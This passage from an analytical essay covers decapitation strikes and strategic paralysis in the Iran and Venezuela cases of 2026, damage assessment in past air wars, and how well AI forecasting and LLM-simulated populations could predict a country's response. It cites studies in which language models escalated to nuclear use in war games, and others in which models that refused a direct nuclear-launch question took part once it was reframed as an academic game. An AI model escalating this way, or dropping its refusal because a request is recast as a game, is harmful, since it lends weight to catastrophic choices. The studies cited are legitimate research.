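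Israel was already moving in this direction. According to the Ifri study, Israeli drones began attacking Basij checkpoints in Tehran in mid-March, and the Israeli military invited Iranians to send it the checkpoints' locations. By the end of the month, it had extended such attacks across the country. The campaign may have killed more than 11,000 members of the Guards, the Basij and the police, but no general uprising had followed by the cease-fire.

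This is evidence, though not decisive, that reversing the rings doesn't bring quick results. The local attacks lasted only about three weeks, and people under bombardment have an obvious reason to stay indoors. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had also told them to stay home until he called for a revolt. Stoil also described a slower route, in which a regime runs out of money to reward its supporters while spending more and more on repression. The blockade could have that effect, but exhausting a regime this way may take years, and Warden's theory was attractive because it promised fast paralysis.

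Stoil names signs of a robust regime that analysts can look for before an attack, such as an organized succession and local security forces that can act on their own. Without such signs, analysts could call a regime robust only after it had survived, and his distinction would be useless. Loyalty is the hardest to judge. Before the war, a government facing mass protests could easily have looked fragile, but its ability to crush them was a sign that it was not.

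### What the killings cost the attackers

In his Just Security article, Schmitt describes the campaign against Iran as a tactical success but a strategic failure. The opening attack disrupted Iran faster than it could respond, but the attackers had no further operation ready to exploit the confusion, and their advantage faded as new Iranian commanders took over. But in Iraq in 2003, according to American doctrine, early attacks on the country's leaders sped up operations against the Republican Guard, and ground forces were in position to exploit those attacks.

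He also thinks that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest source of leverage before any bargaining began. It showed the survivors that the regime's existence was at stake, which gave them a reason to endure almost anything. Pape's argument that governments rarely concede to punishment is consistent with this view. During the war, Pape mainly warned that it might escalate out of control.

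An earlier attack offers some support for Schmitt. In June 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites near the end of a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, and the fighting stopped two days later. Iran accepted a cease-fire much more quickly in that war, when its enemies were not trying to kill its supreme leader. But its enemies also demanded less in 2025, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to killing him.

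The US Air Force manual on strategic attack had already said that attacks on leaders work best against a charismatic authoritarian who is hard to replace, or against a rigid hierarchy. It adds that American forces have often spared enemy leaders so that someone would remain to make peace. An attacker has little control over who replaces a leader it kills. Iran still had someone to make peace with, but Mojtaba Khamenei is at least as hard-line as his father, and the Guards may have gained influence.

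### Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, eight weeks before the attack on Iran, American special forces seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in his compound in Caracas and took him to the United States. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over, as the constitution provided, and then chose to comply with Trump's demands.

Decapitation succeeded in Venezuela, but it did not paralyze the state. The same regime stayed in power under a new leader, who could give the United States what it wanted because the state still worked. The assassination studies would suggest that replacing a leader can change policy in this way where power is concentrated.

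Noël and Tenenbaum think the raid encouraged the White House to underestimate Iran, which was also under sanctions and looked corrupt and unpopular. But the successors in the two countries faced very different choices.

| | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the leadership | Seized the president | Killed the supreme leader and dozens of officials |
| Official successor | The vice president | The dead leader's son |
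| Message to the successor | Cooperate with Washington | Israel would try to kill whoever took over |
| Wider campaign | A single raid | Forty days of bombing and calls for an uprising |
| Result | Cooperation | Resistance |

On March 4, before Iran had named a new leader, Israel's defense minister announced that any successor would be a target. A successor who expects his enemies to kill him whatever he does gains little by conceding. Rodríguez, by contrast, could reasonably expect to remain in office if she cooperated.

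Other differences may matter just as much. Iran had thousands of missiles and drones and could close a strait that much of the world depended on, while Rodríguez had no comparable way to retaliate. Personality may have mattered too. With one case of each kind, nobody can say whether Iran would have cooperated if the attackers had removed only Khamenei and offered his successor a deal.

### When losing its leaders disables a state

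A state is most likely to stop functioning when its leaders are killed if the ruler has no clear successor, officials wait for orders, the security forces serve the ruler personally, and only the ruler can hold the government together. Iran had none of these weaknesses in 2026.

| Condition | A vulnerable state | Iran in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Rivals have equal claims | A new leader within weeks, and planned successors for sensitive posts |
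| Authority | Units wait for the capital | Provincial corps had orders in advance |
| Security forces | Loyal to the ruler, or only to their pay | Enough stayed loyal to the system to keep it in power |
| Dependence on one person | Only the ruler can make the factions cooperate | The Guards and other institutions outlasted him |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The studies of rulers support the importance of personal power, since autocrats without parties or legislatures made the most difference to their countries. Iran provides good evidence that delegated authority can keep forces fighting. The claim about loyalty rests more on reasoning, because researchers can seldom measure loyalty before a crisis. A state can be in danger without having all four weaknesses. If its security forces split between two claimants, a clear constitutional rule for succession may not save it.

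Governments can change these conditions, often because they have seen another country attacked. Iran reorganized the Guards after studying American wars in Serbia, Afghanistan and Iraq. Many rulers avoid delegating command, though, because a provincial commander who can fight without the capital can also turn against it. The rulers most afraid of a coup may therefore be the easiest to paralyze.

Suppose Ardia's president is the only person all the clan elders trust. His death might end their cooperation and leave the army in the occupied province without supplies or instructions. An attacker with only aircraft would then have to wait for the elders to choose another president or for someone in the province to surrender.

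## Can an attacker tell whether a system is paralyzed?

While the attackers wait, they have to decide whether to keep bombing. If Ardia can no longer act as a country, further attacks waste bombs and lives, but if its government is only staying quiet, a pause gives it time to recover. The choice is hard because paralysis occurs inside the enemy's organization, which attackers see mostly from the outside.

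### Three levels of damage

Military staffs approach the problem through battle damage assessment, which estimates what an attack accomplished at three levels. The first is physical damage. The second is loss of function, meaning what the target can no longer do and how long repairs will take. The third is the effect on the target system, the larger network to which the target belongs.

The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) gives an example in which aircraft bomb a headquarters. The first reports show structural damage to 40 percent of the west wing. Analysts then learn that the wing held sensitive communications equipment and that the headquarters has stopped commanding anyone. Finally, they judge that coordination near the front has become much worse because commanders there now depend on slower and more vulnerable communications.

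A good photograph is enough for the first judgment. For the second, the analysts need to know what was in the west wing, whether the bombs broke it and whether the staff had spare equipment in the basement. For the third, they have to study units that nobody bombed and find out which of them relied on this headquarters, who gives them orders now and whether the orders arrive in time. Much of that evidence exists only in the minds of enemy officers.

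The higher levels also take longer. In the guide's rough timetable, commanders use raw reports to direct the current day's attacks, while the fullest analysis supports decisions made four days to several weeks after an attack. Warden had expected Instant Thunder to last six to nine days, so much of the campaign could have been over before anyone knew how the Iraqi state was responding.

### Performance and effectiveness

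A measure of performance records how well the attackers carried out their plan. In Ardia, it might be the number of transformers they destroyed. A measure of effectiveness records whether the plan is producing the result they want. If they want the Ardian army out of the occupied province, they could count the fuel trains that reach the armored corps, or watch for units pulling back.

In its current doctrine on strategic attack, the U.S. Air Force prefers measures that connect the two as directly as possible. It accepts that economic and psychological effects may be impossible to measure directly, in which case analysts have to infer them from other signs. It wants analysts to look for several signs that agree, partly to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.

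The two kinds of measure gave very different results for the 1991 attacks on Iraq's electricity supply. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the air campaign by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), generating capacity fell from about 9,500 megawatts to about 2,500 in the first few days, and eventually to about 1,000. By that measure the attacks were a great success. Some planners had also hoped that the blackout would weaken support for Saddam Hussein, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey found no evidence that it did.

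A badly chosen measure can also make a success look like a failure. Damage assessments confirmed only two complete kills among 11 air defense targets that F-117s attacked on the first night, but Deptula had meant to stop the main air defense centers from working, not to destroy them. The number of aircraft Iraq shot down is a better measure, and GAO found that it did not fall markedly until the fifth day. Lockheed, the F-117's manufacturer, therefore overstated what the attacks achieved on the first night when it said they had collapsed the system, but they may have achieved more than two kills out of 11 suggests.

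### What silence shows

Suppose the attackers have bombed Ardia's capital and heard nothing from the president for a day. He may have no way to reach anyone. Or he may be staying off the air so that nobody can find him. The attackers start by thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. They put the chance of silence at 0.9 if the government is paralyzed and 0.6 if the president is hiding. The probability that the government is paralyzed, given the silence, is then:

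(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

In 100 such cases, 50 governments would be paralyzed, and 45 of those would be silent. In the other 50, the president would be hiding, and 30 of those governments would be silent. Of the 75 silent governments, 45 would be paralyzed, so an attacker who hears nothing can raise the probability of paralysis only from 0.50 to 0.60.

| Probability of paralysis before listening | After silence | After a genuine new message |
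|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

A message changes the attackers' estimate much more than silence does, because a paralyzed government seldom manages to send one. The table also shows that the estimate depends heavily on what the attackers believed beforehand, so a staff already confident in its plan will take silence as confirmation.

Second and third days of silence add little evidence, because a president who decides on Monday to stay off the air will probably do the same on Tuesday. If each silent day were separate evidence, three of them would raise the probability of paralysis from 0.50 to 0.77, but the real increase is smaller.

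In 1991, coalition planners hoped that cutting Iraq's telephone and data cables would force its commanders to use radios, which the coalition could intercept. But before the ground war, Iraqi units in Kuwait mostly stayed off the radio because their security rules forbade it, so their silence did not mean that orders were failing to get through. On February 25, Saddam was apparently still able to send his forces in Kuwait an order to withdraw.

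Missile launches are just as ambiguous. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days, then about one a day, and about three a day in the last week. GAO found no consistent relationship between the number of launches and the number of aircraft sent to stop them, although the lull looked like a result of the coalition's hunt for the launchers. Nobody ever confirmed that a mobile launcher had been destroyed. When Iranian launches dropped in 2026, it was also unclear how many missiles Iran had lost and how many it was saving.

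The silence of Iran's new supreme leader is even less informative. Israel had threatened to kill any successor to Ali Khamenei, so even a healthy leader in full control of the country would have had a strong reason to stay out of sight.

Attackers can learn more by creating a situation in which a hiding government would behave differently from a paralyzed one. For example, they might pretend to prepare a landing on Ardia's coast. Suppose the chance that Ardia moves troops to meet it is 0.8 if the president is hiding and 0.1 if the government is paralyzed. If no troops move, the probability of paralysis rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The test works only if the troops need the president's order to move. If the coastal commander already has instructions to meet any landing, the attackers learn nothing about the president from the troops' movements.

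Attacks on communications make it harder to tell whether a system is paralyzed, because an attacker who cuts every line has no messages left to intercept. The Gulf War Air Power Survey gave this as one reason that completely cutting Baghdad off from its army might not have helped the coalition.

### Leaders, telephones and tanks in 1991

The coalition made nearly 850 strikes on Iraqi leadership and communications targets, more than half of them with guided weapons. F-117s hit the Al Karakh telephone exchange in Baghdad on the first and fifth days. They destroyed its microwave tower and a quarter of its top two floors, where the planners knew the switching equipment was. But by the end of the second week, the planners could see that the national network had not collapsed. Fiber-optic cables and computerized switches were harder to disable than the planners had expected.

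Anyone judging from photographs could also make the opposite mistake and count a working target as destroyed. Bombs could flatten a fiber-optic relay station without cutting the cable, which ran through an underground junction box. Partly because the network kept working, the planners went on looking for new places to attack, and their list of communications targets grew from 56 to almost 150.

Just before the ground offensive, the Joint Chiefs' intelligence staff still listed about 45 leadership and communications targets as operational. GAO later reviewed the Defense Intelligence Agency's final reports and counted the attacks as fully successful against 52 percent of the leadership targets and 57 percent of the communications targets that the agency had assessed.

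Neither percentage shows how close Iraq's government came to paralysis. GAO pointed out that nobody had agreed how many exchanges had to fail, or how isolated Saddam had to be, before his command counted as disrupted. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's analysts thought that so many accurate hits must have disrupted the government a good deal, but they could not estimate how much without information from the Iraqi side. They concluded that the attacks failed if the aim was to kill Saddam or cut him off completely, but probably had some success if it was to make governing harder.

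American officials disagreed about how many Iraqi tanks air attacks had destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, even though tank losses should have been easier to measure than paralysis. Schwarzkopf wanted air attacks to halve the strength of the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait before he sent in ground troops, so his staff kept a running total of kills. They relied heavily on pilots' reports and cockpit video, and discounted many of the claims by rule of thumb. In February the CIA, working mainly from satellite photographs, told the White House that it could confirm far fewer kills. The president's advisers sided with Schwarzkopf.

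Pilot reports and satellite photographs both had serious faults. Pilots told GAO that from high altitude they often could not distinguish a tank from a truck, or tell whether someone had already hit it. A satellite photograph may show an intact hull on a tank that has burned out inside.

After the war, the CIA studied 12 Iraqi divisions with 2,665 tanks and counted 1,135 of them, or 43 percent, as lost to air attacks. This may be too high, because the CIA included every tank that had stayed in place throughout the air campaign, even if it had only broken down. Losses were lower, from 13 to 30 percent, in the three Republican Guard divisions, which the coalition most wanted to destroy.

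An Army team examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis left behind. Iraqi crews had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from aircraft. The team examined whatever tanks it could find, so the sample may not be typical. But an abandoned tank is as useless as a burned one, so if the bombing led crews to leave, counting hits understates its effect.

### The recount in Kosovo and the Iranian nuclear sites

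NATO had a similar dispute after its 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. As the campaign ended, the Pentagon said it had destroyed about 120 tanks in Kosovo. A US Air Force team then searched the province and found 14 wrecked ones. In September, NATO settled on 93, based on the wrecks, video, satellite images and other evidence. It argued that Yugoslav troops had taken many damaged vehicles home. The troops had also built decoys, some of which pilots bombed.

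The figure of 14 tanks is a minimum, and the figure of 93 depends on how much one trusts the indirect evidence. Even an exact count would have been a poor guide to when Yugoslavia's government would concede, because it accepted NATO's terms while much of its army in Kosovo could still fight.

The American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 produced a wider disagreement. President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed the program by a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild the destroyed facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

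These judgments were partly about different things. A collapsed tunnel is physical damage, and a broken centrifuge is a loss of function. The time Iran needs to build a bomb depends on the whole program, including any enriched uranium it moved before the strikes, any equipment it kept elsewhere and decisions its leaders had not yet made. An analyst could therefore assess the tunnel damage correctly and still badly misjudge how long the strikes would delay a bomb.

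In his Just Security article on the air campaign, Michael Schmitt pointed out that the United States attacked Iran again within a year, partly on the grounds that the nuclear danger remained. He argued that aircraft can destroy a building but cannot confirm what was inside it. After five months of the 2026 war, no one had verified where much of the uranium was. Schmitt thought that only new Iranian declarations and inspectors on the ground could settle this, which makes the attackers dependent on a government they have been trying to disable.

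### The cost of not knowing

Most obviously, attackers who can't assess all the damage waste attacks on targets they have already destroyed. Suppose they hit 100 targets in Ardia and destroy 60, but can assess only 40 of the 100. If those 40 are typical, the attackers learn that 24 are destroyed and 16 are not. They know nothing about the other 60, so they attack all of them again, along with the 16 survivors. Of these 76 new attacks, 36 are against targets that no longer work. With complete information, the attackers would have needed only 40 new attacks.

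This proportion is close to the real one. In 1991, according to GAO, analysts assessed 41 percent of the strategic targets for which GAO had strike data. GAO thought unnecessary repeat attacks might partly explain why aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target they destroyed. The U.S. Air Force now admits that it barely planned for assessment before the war. As a result, crews flew repeatedly over well-defended weapons stores and electrical sites long after the first precision strikes had destroyed them.

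Repeat attacks can still be a sensible precaution when a surviving target would be dangerous. Warden's method also requires some repeat attacks, because repair crews put targets back into service. But an attacker who cannot tell a repaired substation from a ruined one has to attack both.

The opposite error is to stop too early. By the end of the 1991 campaign, analysts had rated as fully destroyed 76 percent of the nuclear, biological and chemical targets they assessed. United Nations inspectors later found many more nuclear facilities, and the bombing had damaged less than 15 percent of the total. In April 1991, Iraq also admitted to having 10,000 nerve gas warheads and 1,000 tons of nerve and mustard gas. The attackers had measured their progress against their own target list, which could not include targets they had not discovered.

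Staffs under pressure also tend to count whatever they can. The U.S. Air Force targeting guide says that sorties flown, bombs dropped and days in combat are of very little use in judging attacks on an enemy's supplies. It adds that Schwarzkopf said he had to use these figures in the Gulf War. The guide suggests watching the enemy's behavior instead. An army that switches from attacking to defending may be short of supplies, and how quickly it restocks after an offensive is a clue to how much it lost.

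Results that are easy to count can understate an attack's effects as well as overstate them. After the Second World War, American researchers judged the bombing of Germany mainly by its effect on production. According to the U.S. Air Force, they therefore missed indirect effects, such as the resources Germany diverted to air defense and to its V-1 and V-2 weapons.

### What better sensors can and cannot see

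The case for optimism is that most of these examples are old. In 1996, GAO reported that Pentagon officials still saw problems with the speed, accuracy and capacity of damage assessment, and with judging loss of function. Attackers now have much better tools for all four. A drone can circle over a headquarters for a day and record who comes back to it. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud, which hid many targets in 1991. Other satellites can measure how much of a city's lighting has returned after a blackout. Software can compare before-and-after pictures of thousands of buildings, so a shortage of analysts no longer has to leave most targets unassessed.

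Attackers have probably improved most at judging whether a target has stopped working. If bombs hit a headquarters yesterday, nobody has returned to it, its generators are cold and its radio traffic has stopped, it is very likely no longer working. Attackers can conclude this within hours, without knowing what each part of the building contained.

Combining many weak signs can also do what silence alone cannot. Suppose that silence is 1.5 times as likely from a paralyzed government as from a hiding one. An absence of couriers is twice as likely, and a lack of coordination between army units three times as likely. If the signs are independent, the attackers can multiply the three figures:

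1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9

The probability of paralysis has now risen from even odds to 90 percent. Software suits this work because it can follow far more signs than a human staff can. But the multiplication is valid only if a hiding government would not tend to produce all the signs together. A president who orders everyone to keep still and stay off the air would produce all three. Together they may then be only slightly stronger evidence than the strongest sign alone, which would give 75 percent.

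Reserves are harder to detect, because an attacker has no sign of a missile in an unknown tunnel until someone moves or fires it. Intentions are harder still, because a leader may give the same speech whether he plans to concede next week, plans to hold out for a year, or hasn't decided. Intercepted conversations can help, but officials who suspect that the enemy is listening may say what they want the enemy to hear.

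Orders that leaders issue before a war make paralysis harder to detect. In February 2026, Israeli intelligence knew when and where Iran's leaders would meet, which is about as close a view of an enemy government as an attacker can hope for. But outsiders could not tell whether the government had ordered the later drone strikes on Oman and was denying it, or whether units were acting on old instructions. Even a perfect record of each drone's flight could not have settled the question.

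Attackers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an aim they can test directly. In 1991, the number of aircraft the coalition lost each night was a fair measure of whether Iraq's air defenses still worked. Testing whether a government can still order its army home is harder. The attackers could ask Ardia to stop shelling along the whole front for one hour. If the guns stop, somebody is in command and the troops are obeying. If the guns keep firing, the attackers still won't know whether the president was unable to give the order or chose not to.

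## Could far better modeling make the effects predictable?

An attacker who cannot see inside Ardia's government might try to predict what it will do. Mattis thought that no amount of technology would make this possible, but he was judging staffs who filled in a database by hand. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters, and future systems may do much better. How much that would help an attacker depends on why earlier predictions failed.

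### Four reasons predictions fail

Planners may be wrong about Ardia because they lack facts, because they cannot work out what the facts imply, because small errors grow, or because Ardians react to what they think the attackers expect.

Some of the missing data exists but is hard to get. Ardia's engineers know how long a transformer takes to replace, and a foreign bank knows how much money each clan elder has. A capable modeler with stolen files and intercepted calls could collect such facts and infer others from them. It could also make better use of its data. In Millennium Challenge, the American side gained little from a warning in its own database. But some facts do not exist yet. Spies cannot find out what the president would do in a blackout if he has not decided.

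Too little computation is the easiest of the four problems to fix. If ten things in Ardia could each go either of two ways, planners have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody would ask human forecasters to work through so many, while an AI system can do it for slightly more money. With 60 such uncertainties, though, a machine that checked a million combinations a second would need about 36,500 years, so a good modeler would have to work out which combinations matter and skip the rest.

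An opponent who reacts can make himself unpredictable on purpose. Suppose Ardia can store its spare generators at the port or in a barracks, and the attackers can bomb only one of the two sites. If the president chooses by tossing a coin, even the best possible modeler will pick the right site only half the time. Learning more about the president's character does not help, because the coin determines the choice.

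Presidents rarely decide by coin toss, however, and people who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns that a good modeler could find. The attackers can also keep their forecast secret, so the president cannot react to it. Even if he knows it, he sometimes gains nothing. If all the armored corps' fuel passes through one railway tunnel, he may be certain that the attackers will bomb it but have no other route. Reactions therefore limit prediction most when the opponent has several good options and can guess what the attackers expect.

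### How fast errors grow

In some systems, a tiny difference at the start grows until two nearly identical cases have little in common. Scientists call this chaos, and the weather is the best-known example. A simple formula gives the time for which a forecast stays useful:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is that time, called the prediction horizon. δ is the error in the forecaster's estimate of the starting state, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that errors grow exponentially, so an initial error of δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t and reaches Δ at time T.

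If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. A planner who can accept an error 32 times the initial one can predict ten days ahead, since the error doubles five times in that period. Starting data with half the error would extend this horizon by only two days.

| Accuracy of the starting data | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 17 days |
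| 1,000 times better | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 50 days |

Knowing the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. A forecast for a full year would need starting data about 10⁵³ times more accurate than the original. The formula assumes a perfect model, and any error in the model shortens the forecast horizon further.

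The result depends heavily on λ. If errors took 60 days to double, the same thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by about 600 days, which is long enough for most wars.

Nobody knows what λ is for a society, or whether societies behave this way at all. Meteorologists can run their equations for the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points, but nobody has such equations for a country or can rerun a year of its history. In 1914, a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo brought Archduke Franz Ferdinand within reach of his assassin, and a world war began within weeks. That small accident may have changed the century, or another crisis might soon have started much the same war.

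Institutions can also shrink prediction errors. If a ministry's chief engineer falls ill, a deputy does the work, and a month later the ministry looks much as it would have anyway. This may be one reason most regimes outlive their dictators. Errors could easily grow or shrink at different rates in different parts of one country, for example if its payrolls are stable but its politics are volatile.

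Some totals and averages are predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in a particular town on July 10, but anyone in the Northern Hemisphere can predict that July will be warmer. Suppose that 10,000 people work in Ardia's power system and each has a 90 percent chance of coming to work after an attack. If they decide independently, about 9,000 will come, and the forecast will very rarely be wrong by more than 100. If they all follow their union's decision, either nearly all of them or hardly any may come.

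Kreighbaum expected effects to become less predictable as planners moved from the battlefield up to national strategy, because the systems involved become more complex. Totals such as fuel consumption can be exceptions, because errors in predicting many separate choices partly cancel out. Warden usually wanted effects like a president's decision to withdraw, which is a single choice, so errors in predicting it can't cancel out in this way.

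### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting contests are the best evidence of how well AI predicts real events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting website Metaculus (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the cup before. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system had come third in the spring cup.

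Luck affects who wins any one contest, so comparing teams is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
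| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead last summer was 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Humans did better in the individual rankings, where they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bots also varied widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

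A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. Those questions often concern one-off events, so they resemble a military planner's questions more than forecasts of economic data do.

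However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison and said that language models had not equaled its superforecasters in work for clients. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and admitted that its sample was small, but the old baseline is still a weakness. The Metaculus result does not depend on that baseline, because the professionals and the systems answered the same questions in the same season.

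Forecasts can be accurate on average and still be poor on the questions that matter most. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

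### Forecasting what an attack would change

Contest questions are usually about whether something will happen. Ardia's attackers need to answer a conditional question about what would change if they destroyed the transformers. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before he wrote in November 2026, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. A new test was in preparation.

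A correct answer to a conditional question may still mislead the attackers. Suppose countries whose power stations are bombed often surrender soon afterward. An attacker with that much freedom in the air may already be winning, so the blackouts might have contributed nothing. To estimate the effect of the blackouts, the modeler has to compare cases that are alike in every other important way. Considering many more combinations of circumstances would help, though Alexander knew of no study of how well this works.

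The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to investigate the problem. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure its effects. This is a clever way to test whether AI can reason about causes, but the game has fixed rules, and its designers know all of them.

Unprecedented change is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI solved one by November. Alexander describes AI progress as an anomaly in forecasters' otherwise good record. A simultaneous attack on all of a country's vital points might be another, since forecasters would have few earlier cases to learn from.

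### Simulated people

Planners could instead use language models to simulate how thousands of Ardians would respond to a blackout. Researchers have tried this method on easier problems, mostly predicting how Americans answer surveys.

The most encouraging result comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond. Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and human forecasters did no better.

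A high correlation shows that the model could tell larger effects from smaller ones, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large. Hoq and Weninger (2026) tested the accuracy of effect sizes more directly in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. They turned each human response in a survey experiment into a prompt, asked several models for an answer from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistics on both sets of answers. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not consistently match their size.

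An article from QUT, an Australian university, gives the same warning about using AI to test persuasive messages. It also describes a study in which combining AI and human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Someone choosing between two vaccination messages may only need to know which is better. Ardia's attackers need to know how large the effect is, since a blackout that turns 5 percent of the elders against the war is very different from one that turns 60 percent.

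Simulated people also don't reliably show what a population thinks. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, ran four experiments for the survey firm Verasight on AI versions of individual respondents. One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less familiar questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Larger models and more data did not help. Verasight has a commercial interest in this result, but Pew Research Center also found that simulated surveys estimated the public mood badly and made especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

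The Pew study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors would be serious for someone planning an attack. Pew had noted in a discussion of earlier studies that AI also understates disagreement. A coup or a revolt often begins with a minority. If the simulated elders all think alike, the planners may miss the two who would break with the president, or expect all of them to do so together.

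Language models have also played national leaders in war games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which researchers had five models run simulated countries in groups of eight. Some games began in peace, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated.

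A model's response can also depend on wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) placed nine models in a crisis between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. In every round, each side chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning a nuclear launch, and the researchers changed only the language of the game. They presented it as an academic exercise because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. All nine took part once the same decision was a move in a game. A planner who uses a model to stand in for Ardia's president would have to decide whether the president would act more like the models that refused, the models that played, or neither.

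Nobody can calculate an error rate for such war games the way Morris and colleagues could for polls, because there is no set of real nuclear crises to compare them with. More capable models may imitate people better, but planners would still have trouble checking the imitation where it matters most.

### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best human forecasters are already close to a limit set by chance, so AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting geopolitical events. A fair die is the extreme case, because no amount of skill can raise the odds of predicting the next roll above one in six. According to Prospect's summary of their work, they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. Their doubts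 come partly from experience. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor described finding major methodological flaws in models that were said to predict civil wars.

The near tie of summer 2026 fits their prediction, but we would also expect one if the bots were about to overtake the professionals. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, then only one more by the summer. That might be a ceiling, or it might be two noisy results close together. AI's first victory in the Metaculus Cup is some evidence against a ceiling, though winning a contest takes some luck.

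*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, offers better support for a limit on forecasting accuracy. It compared 527 forecasters with the market prices they had been shown. Of these, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster who copied the price would have done about as well as the best. But a market price pools what many traders know, so a limit near that price is higher than any one person's limit. It also applies mainly to forecasters who have the same public information as the traders.

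An attacker might have much better information. The elders' next decision may look like chance to outsiders but be fairly predictable to someone who has been listening to their telephone calls. Some of the apparent limit on prediction comes from missing data, and a capable modeler with good spies could overcome that part.

AI could also help an attacker even if it forecast no better than the best humans. A team of superforecasters is slow and expensive, so a military staff could consult one on only a few questions, but an AI system could assess every step of every plan. If this let planners replace steps that work 80 percent of the time with steps that work 90 percent of the time, a five-step plan's chance of success would rise from 33 to 59 percent, which is still far from certain.

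### Control instead of prediction

The best argument for optimism is that an attacker needs control, which can be much easier than prediction. A driver cannot predict every gust of wind on a two-hour trip but stays on the road by watching and steering. By the prediction formula, if errors double every two days, an error left alone for 30 days grows almost 33,000 times larger. An attacker who measures Ardia's condition every day with the same accuracy never works with an error more than 41 percent larger than the original.

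Kreighbaum likewise thought that planners could not easily regulate an air campaign without feedback on its progress. Better modeling would speed up the corrections. AI could rewrite attack orders in minutes as reports came in, which would partly answer Szafranski's complaint that the orders were always out of date. The attacker still has to observe the enemy, which is hard for the same reasons that paralysis is hard to detect. It also needs some way to influence how the enemy responds. For example, learning that the elders have rallied to the president helps little if no available action would change their minds.

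An attacker can also choose a plan that works reasonably well whatever the enemy does. The table gives invented chances that Ardia will withdraw from the province.

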